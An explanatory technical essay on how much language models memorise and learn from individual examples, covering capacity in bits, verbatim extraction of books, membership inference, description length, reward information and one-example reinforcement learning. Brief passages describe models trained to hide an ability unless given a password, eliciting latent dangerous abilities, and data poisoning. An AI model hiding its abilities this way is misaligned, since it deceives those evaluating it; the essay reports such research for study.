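Even so, capacity limits how much a large model can keep of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, the average is

28.8 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

A 1,000-token document would get about 2 bits on average, enough to quadruple its probability. This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models, but even 10 times the capacity would give only 20 bits per document.

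Even with such a small average, the model could store some texts in full. Suppose a reference model needs 2.5 bits per token to encode ordinary prose, so that storing a 1,000-token document completely takes 2,500 bits. If the 8-billion-weight model stored nothing else, it could then hold about 11.5 million complete documents, or one in 1,300 of the 15 billion documents in the training data.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found this kind of unevenness when they tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it reproduced nearly the whole book. On the assumptions above, storing a book of 100,000 tokens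 would take 250,000 bits, about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion weights could hold.

Repetition probably explains much of this, because a famous book appears on the web in many copies and quotations. The budget applies to distinct information, so storing a text once saves bits on every copy. Unusual text can also take up a large share of it. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, the most memorised passages tended to contain rare words, often in languages other than English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

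How much a model keeps of a text also depends on when the text appears in training. OLMo 2 1B kept about 0.032 bits per token of the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted near the end of its training. A model with a billion weights that trains on 4 trillion tokens can store an average of only 0.0009 bits per token, about 35 times less. If the model kept as much per token from all 50 billion tokens of the final stage, without overlap, that information would fill nearly half its capacity, leaving the rest for text from the much longer earlier stage. This fits the forgetting described earlier, although a saving on one text may partly reflect information that helps with many others.

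### Extraction depends on how few bits remain

Researchers were testing language models for memorised text long before anyone counted bits this way. The simplest test is extraction, a strict form of the recall test in which the model must continue a training text exactly. Cooper and colleagues gave the models 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability of the next 50. They counted the text as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%, which is equivalent to compressing the 50-token ending to no more than 10 bits.

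Extraction therefore depends on how many bits remain, while unintended memorisation depends on how many the model has saved. These invented cases show how far apart the two can be:

| 50-token ending | Reference model | Trained model | Unintended memorisation | Probability of exact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 101 to 125 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 bits | 3% |
| A news report | 150 bits | 120 bits | 30 bits | about 1 in 10³⁶ |
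| A famous speech | 130 bits | 2 bits | 128 bits | 25% |

A model can complete the list of numbers without having stored it. The model has stored a lot about the news report, but nobody will ever extract it.

Real models can also complete texts that were not in their training data. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the texts a model could complete word for word from its training data, then retrained it from scratch. The retrained model could still complete about 40% of them. When the researchers instead deleted every sequence that shared even a short run of tokens with those texts, the share fell to about 1%. Near-copies left in the data after the first deletion probably explain many of the completions, and other texts were easy to continue by generalising. A successful extraction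 is still good evidence that the model trained on something very similar, but doesn't prove that it trained on a particular document.

### Canaries measure a known secret

The canaries that researchers use to audit privacy guarantees can also measure memorisation. If the canary is an invented secret, they check whether the finished model favours it over alternatives that they could equally well have planted. The usual score, called exposure, comes from ranking all the possible secrets by the probability the model gives them:

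exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the planted code ranks 100th, its exposure is 6.6 bits, and if it ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. Because exposure depends only on rank, it can reach its maximum while the model is still unlikely to produce the code. If the top-ranked code has a probability of 0.1%, its code length is 10 bits, compared with 13.3 for a random guess, so by the compression measure the model has stored only 3.3 bits of it.

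Because the researchers choose the secret at random, they know the right reference exactly. Tan and colleagues used this to measure storage in bits during fine-tuning. They trained an adapter for three passes over 2,000 prompts, a few of which asked for secret numbers. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number if the number appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. Even the number that appeared once was used in training three times, once in each pass.

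This result is for supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains directly on the correct answer. Tan and colleagues also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when it generates a correct answer. With GRPO, the adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never produced the right number and so had almost nothing to learn from. On ordinary three-digit additions, the two methods reached about the same accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored a total of about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples and GRPO stored about 57, both tiny fractions of what the adapter could hold.

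Canaries differ from ordinary text. A random number is harder to predict than most sentences, and nothing else in the data helps the model learn it. Canary tests therefore measure how well a training procedure stores arbitrary secrets, but not how much the model kept of a particular web page.

### Membership inference looks for any trace

Membership inference means determining only whether a text was in the training data. The simplest method is to guess that it was if the model's loss on the text is low. This can work even when extraction fails completely, because a small reduction in loss may be enough to distinguish training texts from others. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a loss-based test had an F1 score of 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. The F1 score combines the share of training texts the test found with the share of its positive guesses that were right, and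 a perfect score is 1.

Hayes and colleagues found the same separation in a more realistic setting. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in a model's training data, 713 were in it. None was practical to extract. Even for the easiest, it would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly.

Membership inference becomes harder as the training data grows relative to the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimate that a loss-based test does no better than guessing on an average text from a modern language model's training data. Repeating the training data makes membership inference easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 140 million weights for ten epochs, their attack's score rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

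The main obstacle is that some texts are much easier to predict than others, whether or not the model trained on them. A good reference model removes most of this variation, just as it does in the compression measure. Banaei and colleagues tested several references on the documents that appeared once in their experiment:

| Reference for the comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 |
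| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The twin | 0.767 |

The model trained in a different order did nearly as well as the twin. An outsider could in principle train such a model, but would need to know the original data mixture.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best average score was 0.68, which two tests reached. One of them compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after compression by zlib, an ordinary file compressor that in effect serves as a crude reference model. That test's average score rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text.

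In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the zlib test scored only 0.517. One likely reason is that they matched their documents on difficulty. Shi and colleagues matched their texts on vocabulary, and where possible on date and quality, but not on difficulty. Their higher scores may therefore partly reflect differences between the texts that existed before training.

Fine-tuned models are a more promising target, because the original model is often available and was not trained on the new data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the original model as a reference and compares the two models' probabilities for tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. This takes one pass of the text through each model, whereas some earlier attacks needed dozens.

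Success also varies a lot between kinds of document. With the twin as reference and a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of the inserted posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most of the flagged documents can be false alarms if few of the candidates were in the training data. The test identified 79% of the papers that appeared eight times, but if only one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, just 13% of the papers it flagged would have been there.

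## How much of what an example teaches applies to new cases?

A model can store a random string without getting better at anything else, so the number of stored bits doesn't show how much an example helps with new cases. Measuring that requires held-out data. One approach adds up the model's log loss, in bits, on each training example just before training on it, then subtracts the trained model's expected loss on the same number of new examples. This gives a total for the whole dataset, but it is hard to divide that total among individual examples.

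### Coding each label before training on it

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She compresses the first answer using the model's predictions, as in arithmetic coding, and sends it to Bob, who decodes it with his copy. Both then train on that question and answer in the same way. Their copies stay identical, so Alice can compress the second answer with the updated model, and so on. This is called prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"). At the end, Bob has all the answers and the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

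The length of the whole message is

loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ,

where lossᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. Engineers usually have this number already, because it is the training loss added up over the first epoch. Later epochs add nothing to the message, since Bob can repeat the training by himself.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses the same total as an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise a dataset, and estimates this limit at around 1 bit per token for typical language model data. But much of this information is detail no model could have predicted, and storing it would not help a model predict new text.

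### Surplus and excess description length

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, remove the unpredictable part by subtracting a fixed loss for each example. If that is the best loss the model could achieve, then

surplus description length = (loss₁ + … + lossₙ) − n × best achievable loss.

On a graph of loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line. The definition assumes an endless supply of fresh data, and the best achievable loss is usually unknown. Users can choose a target loss instead, but if the model never reaches it, the result is only a lower bound.

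Donoway, Joren and colleagues, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss that the finished model actually achieves on held-out data:

excess description length = (loss₁ + … + lossₙ) − n × final held-out loss.

Suppose the losses on four examples are 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final held-out loss is 1 bit. The message takes 7 bits, and the finished model would need 4 bits for four new answers, so the excess description length is 3 bits. If the best achievable loss were 0.5 bits, the surplus description length would be 5 bits. If more epochs lowered the held-out loss to 0.75 bits, the excess would rise to 4 bits, even though the message would still take 7 bits.

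### Why the total doesn't divide among the examples

The 3 bits are the sum (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1), but the terms don't measure how much each example taught the model, because each loss comes from before the model trained on that example. The first term is how much higher the starting model's loss was than the finished model's. It would still be 2 if the model had learned nothing from the first example and everything from the others.

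Suppose that only one of four training examples is useful, that it lowers the held-out loss from 3 bits to 1, and that each training example is exactly as hard as the average held-out one.

| Useful example | Terms | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 bits |
| Second | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 bits |
| Fourth | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 bits |

The useful example does the same amount of good in every row, but the total quadruples when it comes last. In general, let dᵢ be the fall in held-out loss when the model trains on example i. For a single pass through the data, the expected excess description length is

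d₁ + 2d₂ + 3d₃ + … + n dₙ,

because an improvement from example i comes too late to shorten the code for the first i answers.

For a single example, dᵢ is the better measure. If the losses of 3, 2, 1 and 1 match the held-out losses at the same points, the four examples lower the held-out loss by 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits, a total of 2 bits per new question. dᵢ can also be negative, as it was for the coin predictor's first head when the coin was fair. The one-step formula estimates dᵢ from gradients. However, dᵢ measures the change at one moment in one training run, and later steps may undo it.

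The result also depends on how many of the held-out cases the example helps with. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of cases, learning it lowers the average loss by only πΔ. An example that saves 5 bits on one case in 1,000 therefore lowers the average by 0.005 bits, which would be as easy to miss as the benefit of Feldman and Zhang's rare images.

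### Do random labels give zero?

A model can't learn anything from random labels that applies to new cases, and Donoway and colleagues argue that the expected excess description length is then zero. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 1/2 to each answer for 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. Encoding those labels takes 1,000 bits, and encoding 1,000 new labels with the finished model would also take 1,000 bits, so the difference between the two is zero.

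This works only if the held-out loss stays at chance. Suppose the engineer trains for many more epochs, until the model has memorised the labels and is 90% confident in its answers to new questions as well. Half of those answers are right, with a loss of 0.15 bits each, and half are wrong, with a loss of 3.32 bits each. The average loss is 1.74 bits, so the excess description length is 1,000 − 1,737 = −737 bits.

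The paper allows for negative values. Its proof that the expected value is at least zero assumes that training steps don't raise the held-out loss on average, and a model that memorises its training examples and predicts confidently breaks this assumption. The paper's claim that random labels give a value near zero however long training lasts is therefore too strong.

The value can also be positive if the model starts out overconfident and learns to spread its probability more evenly. The frozen model in Tan and colleagues' experiments could improve a lot in this way, because it initially encoded random strings much less efficiently than a uniform guess would.

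### Can a yes-or-no label teach more than one bit?

Donoway and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits of information about the rule behind the data, even though its entropy is at most 1 bit. This is true of a particular label, but the average information over the possible labels is at most 1 bit.

Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner has found the rule, and its uncertainty falls from 10 bits to zero. But it had given "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so the surprise was also 10 bits. If the answer is "no", the learner can rule out only one of the 1,024 rules, which is worth 0.0014 bits. The average gain is

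(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 = 0.011 bits.

Other questions divide the rules more evenly:

| Rules that answer "yes" | Gain from "yes" | Gain from "no" | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 64 of 1,024 | 4 bits | 0.093 bits | 0.337 bits |
| 512 of 1,024 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The average never exceeds 1 bit, so finding the rule takes at least ten questions on average. The paper says that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as log m, where m is the number of rules, even when the label's entropy is small. This is a mistake, because the mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy.

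The paper's formal result, called hypothesis collapse, has two conditions. Exactly one rule must fit the label the learner sees, and every possible label must fit the same number of rules. Together, these conditions require exactly one rule for each label. With 1,024 rules, there must be 1,024 possible labels, so the label carries 10 bits of surprise and provides 10 bits about the rule. With yes-or-no labels, there can be only two rules.

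A small label can still have a large effect. One bit of information about the rule may save a bit on every later question, as in the opening section's example with two rules. A teacher who knows the rule can also convey information through the choice of question. If the teacher always picks the question whose answer is "yes" only under the correct rule, a learner who knows this can identify the rule before hearing the answer.

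A neural network may also respond to a label differently from an ideal learner. It might give "yes" a probability of 1/2, then change its behaviour a great deal after one training step on that label. The label would carry only 1 bit of information, but the improvement on new cases could be large. Most of the information behind that improvement would have come from pretraining, and the label would only have made the model more likely to do something it could already do.

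### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

This possibility is the main reason for the paper's interest in excess description length. Fine-tuning may elicit an ability that a model already has but doesn't normally show, or it may teach a new one. The difference matters for safety, because someone with little data might be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already there. Donoway and colleagues propose these signs for telling the two apart:

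| | Eliciting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length per example, as the dataset grows | Falls throughout | Rises at first |
| Total, relative to the improvement | Small | Large |
| Bits per trained weight at which a small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 | More than 1 |

A toy model explains the rise. Suppose a task consists of K separate facts, each training example reveals one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. After n examples, the expected excess description length is approximately

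K × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)] bits.

With 1,000 facts, this gives:

| Examples | Facts known | Excess per example | Fall in held-out loss from one more example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.047 bits | 0.00090 bits |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.264 bits | 0.00037 bits |
| 1,790 | 83% | 0.298 bits | 0.00017 bits |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.192 bits | 0.000007 bits |

Each new example teaches less than the one before because it is more likely to repeat a known fact, so the last column falls from the start. The excess per example still rises until about 1,790 examples, because late improvements count more in the total.

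An ability that needed only one or two examples would follow the same curve, but its peak would come too early to see in most datasets. The shape of the curve therefore mainly shows how many examples the model needs. This number is useful evidence of whether the model already had the ability, but a new skill that was very easy to learn could produce a similar curve.

A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments on several model families, with tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information. With only one example, excess description length equals the expected fall in held-out loss, so the weighting problem doesn't arise.

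The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues first taught some models the relevant skill in another form, such as multiplication in operator notation. According to their summary, training on the target task then showed the signs of eliciting a skill instead of teaching it, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The task was the same, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Shuffling the labels also brought the excess description length close to zero, so the finished models in these experiments were probably not badly overconfident.

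Earlier work found similar effects in models that researchers knew had the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few demonstrations could recover most of it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning could close.

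The number of weights that need training may also reveal hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers already suspected of tending to express emotional distress. Training 5% of the adapter's weights brought out this behaviour about as strongly as training all of them. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%.

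But the controls complicate the interpretation. Gemma could presumably already write Greek and mention birds, so fine-tuning only had to make it do so unprompted. The test may therefore measure how close a behaviour is to what the model already tends to do, rather than whether the model is capable of it.

### How many bits does a reward carry?

So far, excess description length applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is often only whether the model's own attempt passed or failed, which provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average.

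Thinking Machines Lab derives the limit from the training rule. In a basic policy gradient method, the update from one attempt is

advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt,

where the advantage says how much better the reward was than expected. The model generated the attempt itself, so the gradient contains no new information about what earns a reward. Only the advantage does, and the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage has entropy. In one experiment, the lab trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for that model had 3 million weights, and it performed as well as full fine-tuning.

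A reward carries much less than 1 bit if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* compares the average information in the reward with the surprise at seeing the correct answer:

| Chance of passing | Surprise at the correct answer | Average information in pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits |
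| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

On average, the correct answer carries at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who sees the answer can also tell whether the attempt passed. If the model is right 90% of the time and its confidence reflects this, the answer provides at least 0.47 bits on average. The reward appears to carry more information in the last row because the middle column gives the surprise when the model's preferred answer is right, while the last column averages over both outcomes.

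Reinforcement learning does have a disadvantage at the other end of the table, where success is rare. A single success at odds of 1 in 100,000 would provide 16.6 bits, but the model would need 100,000 attempts on average to get one. In a small test on the blog page *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a network needed 2 supervised examples to learn one value out of 100, and 129 attempts when it was told only whether each guess was right.

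Longer attempts make the difference even larger. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token. If an attempt at a hard problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, a pass-or-fail reward offers less than 0.0001 bits per token. Both figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a reward with partial credit could provide more information than a pass-or-fail one.

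### Are those few bits worth more?

Patel and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay both make the point that a bit about whether an attempt succeeded may be much more useful than a bit about the wording of a web page. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A written solution mixes the steps that matter with incidental details of style, and supervised training makes the model copy both. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts.

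They tested this on school maths problems with adapters so small that they could store very little:

| Trained weights | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold no more than 208 bits, while the rewards from about 90,000 attempts could have provided up to 90,000 bits. So the adapter can't have stored much new mathematics, and most of the ability must already have been in the model. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how to present an answer. In another set of results, the same model scored 88.2% without training and 91.8% with 13 trained weights. Those weights still raised its average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training.

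The 1-bit limit applies to each attempt, so a single problem can supply far more if the model tries it many times and some attempts pass. Almost no attempts passed for the secrets that Tan and colleagues' adapter failed to store. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model made 1,536 attempts and got between 0 and 10 right. The code length fell by 0.10 bits for codes that the model never guessed correctly and by 0.48 bits for the one it guessed correctly ten times. On three-digit additions, by contrast, the same method raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 94%.

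## When does one example visibly change what a model does?

Most single examples change a model's answers too little to notice. Researchers have found exceptions, including an invented story that affected answers to unrelated questions and a maths problem that doubled a model's test score. In both cases the model trained on the example many times, so the number of exposures matters as well as the number of examples.

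### A surprising word spreads to unrelated answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested how training on a new text affects a model's answers about other things. They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to words in random order. One starts with hurricanes and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

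Each text had its own training run. It replaced one of the eight examples in a batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, while the other seven came from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset or from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues then calculated two ratios:

memorisation ratio = probability of the keyword in its original context after training / the same probability before training,

priming ratio = average, over other prompts, of the keyword's probability after training / its probability before.

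The other prompts had the same theme as the keyword but nothing else in common with the text. For "vermilion", they included unfinished sentences about the colour of sand and polluted water. After training on the text about joy, the model described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this spread "priming". It was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts had a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

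A high priming ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model often produces the word, as these invented numbers show:

| Prompt | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of sand | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The colour of the sunset | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 2 |

The average ratio is 501, but almost all of that comes from one prompt, after which the model would still hardly ever produce the keyword. Sun and colleagues therefore also generated short continuations and counted how often they contained the keyword. The overall result was the same.

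The researchers compared eight properties of the texts that they could measure before training, such as length, readability and loss. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model initially gave the keyword in its original context. Priming tended to occur when this probability was below about one in a thousand (10 bits of surprise), and there was little priming when it was higher. The pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, but it was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it.

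The pattern also appeared when the text was in only one of every 20 batches, and three presentations were enough for it to appear. Each time, the text made up an eighth of the batch, a far larger share than a web page gets in pretraining. The experiments show that repeated exposure to one text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, but they don't show that a single exposure is enough.

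Data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants harmful training data, generally takes more than one document, but the number can be tiny compared with the size of the dataset.

### Reducing the spread

Surprising texts also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that surprise causes priming. To test whether it does, Sun and colleagues took the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword and rewrote them to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, one text described a ripe banana as mainly vermilion. The new version first described the banana as bright red-orange, then as vermilion. This made the keyword much less surprising while keeping the claim the same.

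The rewriting reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. This is good evidence that surprise affects priming, although the rewriting also added related words and changed the style. Because the researchers had chosen the texts with the highest scores, some of the drop could be regression to the mean. But in PaLM 2, plain paraphrases and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences reduced priming less, which suggests that making the keyword more predictable caused some of the drop.

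They found a second remedy by accident. After 20 batches, they compared the weights with their values before training and undid some of the changes. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming. When they instead undid the largest 8% and kept the rest, median priming in PaLM 2 fell by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model got no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. The paper does not explain why this works.

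It also doesn't explain why surprise leads to priming. A surprising keyword may need a larger change in the model before its probability gets close to 1, and some of this change may spill over into other contexts. In PaLM 2, texts with a larger rise in memorisation over the first five training steps also had a larger rise in priming, which fits this idea. But Gemma and Llama showed no such link, even though surprise predicted priming in those models too.

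### Do sudden drops in loss show learning from one pass?

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) reports an unusual training loss curve from fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions. The loss stayed fairly flat within the later epochs but fell suddenly between them, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 after the second. If these losses are in nats per answer, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from 45% to 61% and then to more than 82%.

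At the start of the second epoch, the model has seen each question only once, so Howard and Whitaker concluded that a single pass was enough for it to start memorising them. They first suspected a bug, but other people had seen the same pattern with different software, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

*Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, a companion Weights & Biases report by Whitaker, compares two ways of training Llama 2 7B. Three epochs on 5,000 examples produced the sudden drops, but one epoch on 15,000 examples did not. The drops therefore depend on repeating the data and don't just reflect general progress.

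Howard and Whitaker also trained a model for two epochs, in the same order, with a learning rate that rose over the first tenth of each epoch and then gradually fell. In the second epoch, the training loss did not drop immediately, because the model had seen the first questions in the first epoch when the rate was still low. The loss then fell sharply on the questions the model had first seen at a high rate, and rose again towards the end of the epoch. While the training loss was falling, the loss on held-out questions got worse, as we'd expect if memorising answers was making the model overconfident.

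This supports the explanation, but the test can't separate the effect of the original exposure from that of the current learning rate. Each question came up at the same point in both cycles, so its learning rate was the same in both epochs. Changing the schedule in only the first epoch would have separated the two effects.

*The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (Liu and Ma, 2024) offers another explanation for a similar pattern. When Liu and Ma trained small language models, the loss dropped at the start of each epoch and then gradually climbed. They attribute this partly to the Adam training rule and partly to reshuffling the data between epochs. After reshuffling, some examples from the end of one epoch come up again almost immediately, while the model and Adam's momentum still reflect them. The pattern nearly vanished when the order stayed the same. It also appeared when they used Adam to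 minimise 10,000 simple quadratic functions, so it does not require a language model.

Howard and Whitaker kept the order of examples fixed in their two-epoch test, so reshuffling can't explain the result. But reshuffling could make the drops look sharper in other runs. Liu and Ma's explanation also involves some memory of recent examples, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

Even if the model did memorise the questions, overconfidence would not necessarily make it less accurate on new ones. In a later three-epoch run, the loss on held-out questions rose in the last epoch, but a score based on the model's top three answers kept improving.

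### Can one exposure store a passage word for word?

Exact recall is a stricter test of memory than a fall in loss. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) put new 256-token passages into the first batch of a resumed pretraining run and tested the models every ten steps. With batches of 128, the largest model (6.9 billion weights) could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of a passage after one exposure. When they shuffled the tokens, the longest match was about 5.

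Larger batches reduced the number of tokens recalled. Huang and colleagues therefore consider it extremely unlikely that models of this size could memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure in ordinary pretraining, which uses batches of 1,024. Even the 12 tokens may be an overestimate, because the team restarted the training rule without its running averages, which they say gives the first few batches an unusually large effect.

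They also looked at sequences that a model seemed to have memorised even though they were rare in its training data. These were false alarms of the kinds described earlier: more than half followed a template, and others were simple patterns, such as ordered numbers, or variants of more common texts.

Exact memorisation after one pass is more common in fine-tuning, but still rare. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million sequences for one epoch, then gave them 50 tokens of each sequence and tested whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. The share that Pythia 1.4B memorised ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for emails, excluding sequences it could already complete before fine-tuning.

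The memorised sequences were on average less surprising than the others, which is the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result for priming. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. To reproduce a passage exactly, a model must rank each of its tokens first, which takes less learning if most of them are already likely. The priming ratio measures the relative rise in one word's probability, which can be very large if the word was initially very unlikely.

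Many of the memorised sequences also shared text with other fine-tuning examples. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that had similar starting losses and improved by similar amounts after one training step. Among the sequences of mathematical text that improved fastest, the memorised ones had a median of about 4,700 matching eight-token strings elsewhere in the data, compared with 35 for the others. A model may therefore have seen parts of a sequence more than once even if the whole sequence appears only once in the dataset.

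### Reinforcement learning with one maths problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score.

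The model attempted the one problem 1,024 times per step, with 128 copies in each batch and eight attempts at each copy. The best results came after nearly 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts, but most of the improvement came much earlier. With another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, the score reached 69.8% after 60 steps, or about 61,000 attempts.

The model could soon solve the training problem almost every time, but its test scores continued to rise. This is possible because the training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others in the same group:

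advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If all eight attempts in a group succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If seven succeed and one fails, the failure has an advantage of about −2.6 and each success about 0.4. Wang and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, an extra term in the loss that favours more varied outputs. The bonus caused occasional failures, so the model still had something to learn from. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150.

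Wang and colleagues tested 14 problems separately, and all of them raised the model's MATH500 score. Twelve raised it by at least 28 percentage points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points, even though the model almost never earned a reward on them because one had a wrong answer in the dataset and the other was too hard.

Further controls with the sail problem show how much of the improvement doesn't require a reward for correct answers:

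| Treatment | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem and a worked answer in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training with the entropy bonus only | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any answer in a readable format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for correctness, last step of the problem only | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Reward for correctness, whole problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
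| Reward for correctness, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The dataset's answer to the sail problem was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7, but correcting it made little difference. Replacing 12.8 with 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, lowered the MATH500 score from 74.8% to 57.0%. Both scores come from the best saved copy of the model in each run. Measured the same way, a run with every part of the training loss switched off scored 39.8%, so selecting the best copy may add a few points.

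### Did the model learn mathematics, format or confidence?

Better formatting seems to explain most of the improvement on MATH500. Rewarding any readable answer, correct or not, produced 80% of the MATH500 gain that came from rewarding correct answers, and two-thirds of the gain on the six-test average. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in 60% of its responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. But the training did more than move correct answers into boxes, because a second model that graded the responses without requiring a box gave the untrained model 35.8%, almost the same score as when a box was required.

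*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found a similar pattern with more than one training problem. For the first 15 steps, rewarding only the format worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and the paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format. After that, the model rewarded only for format barely improved.

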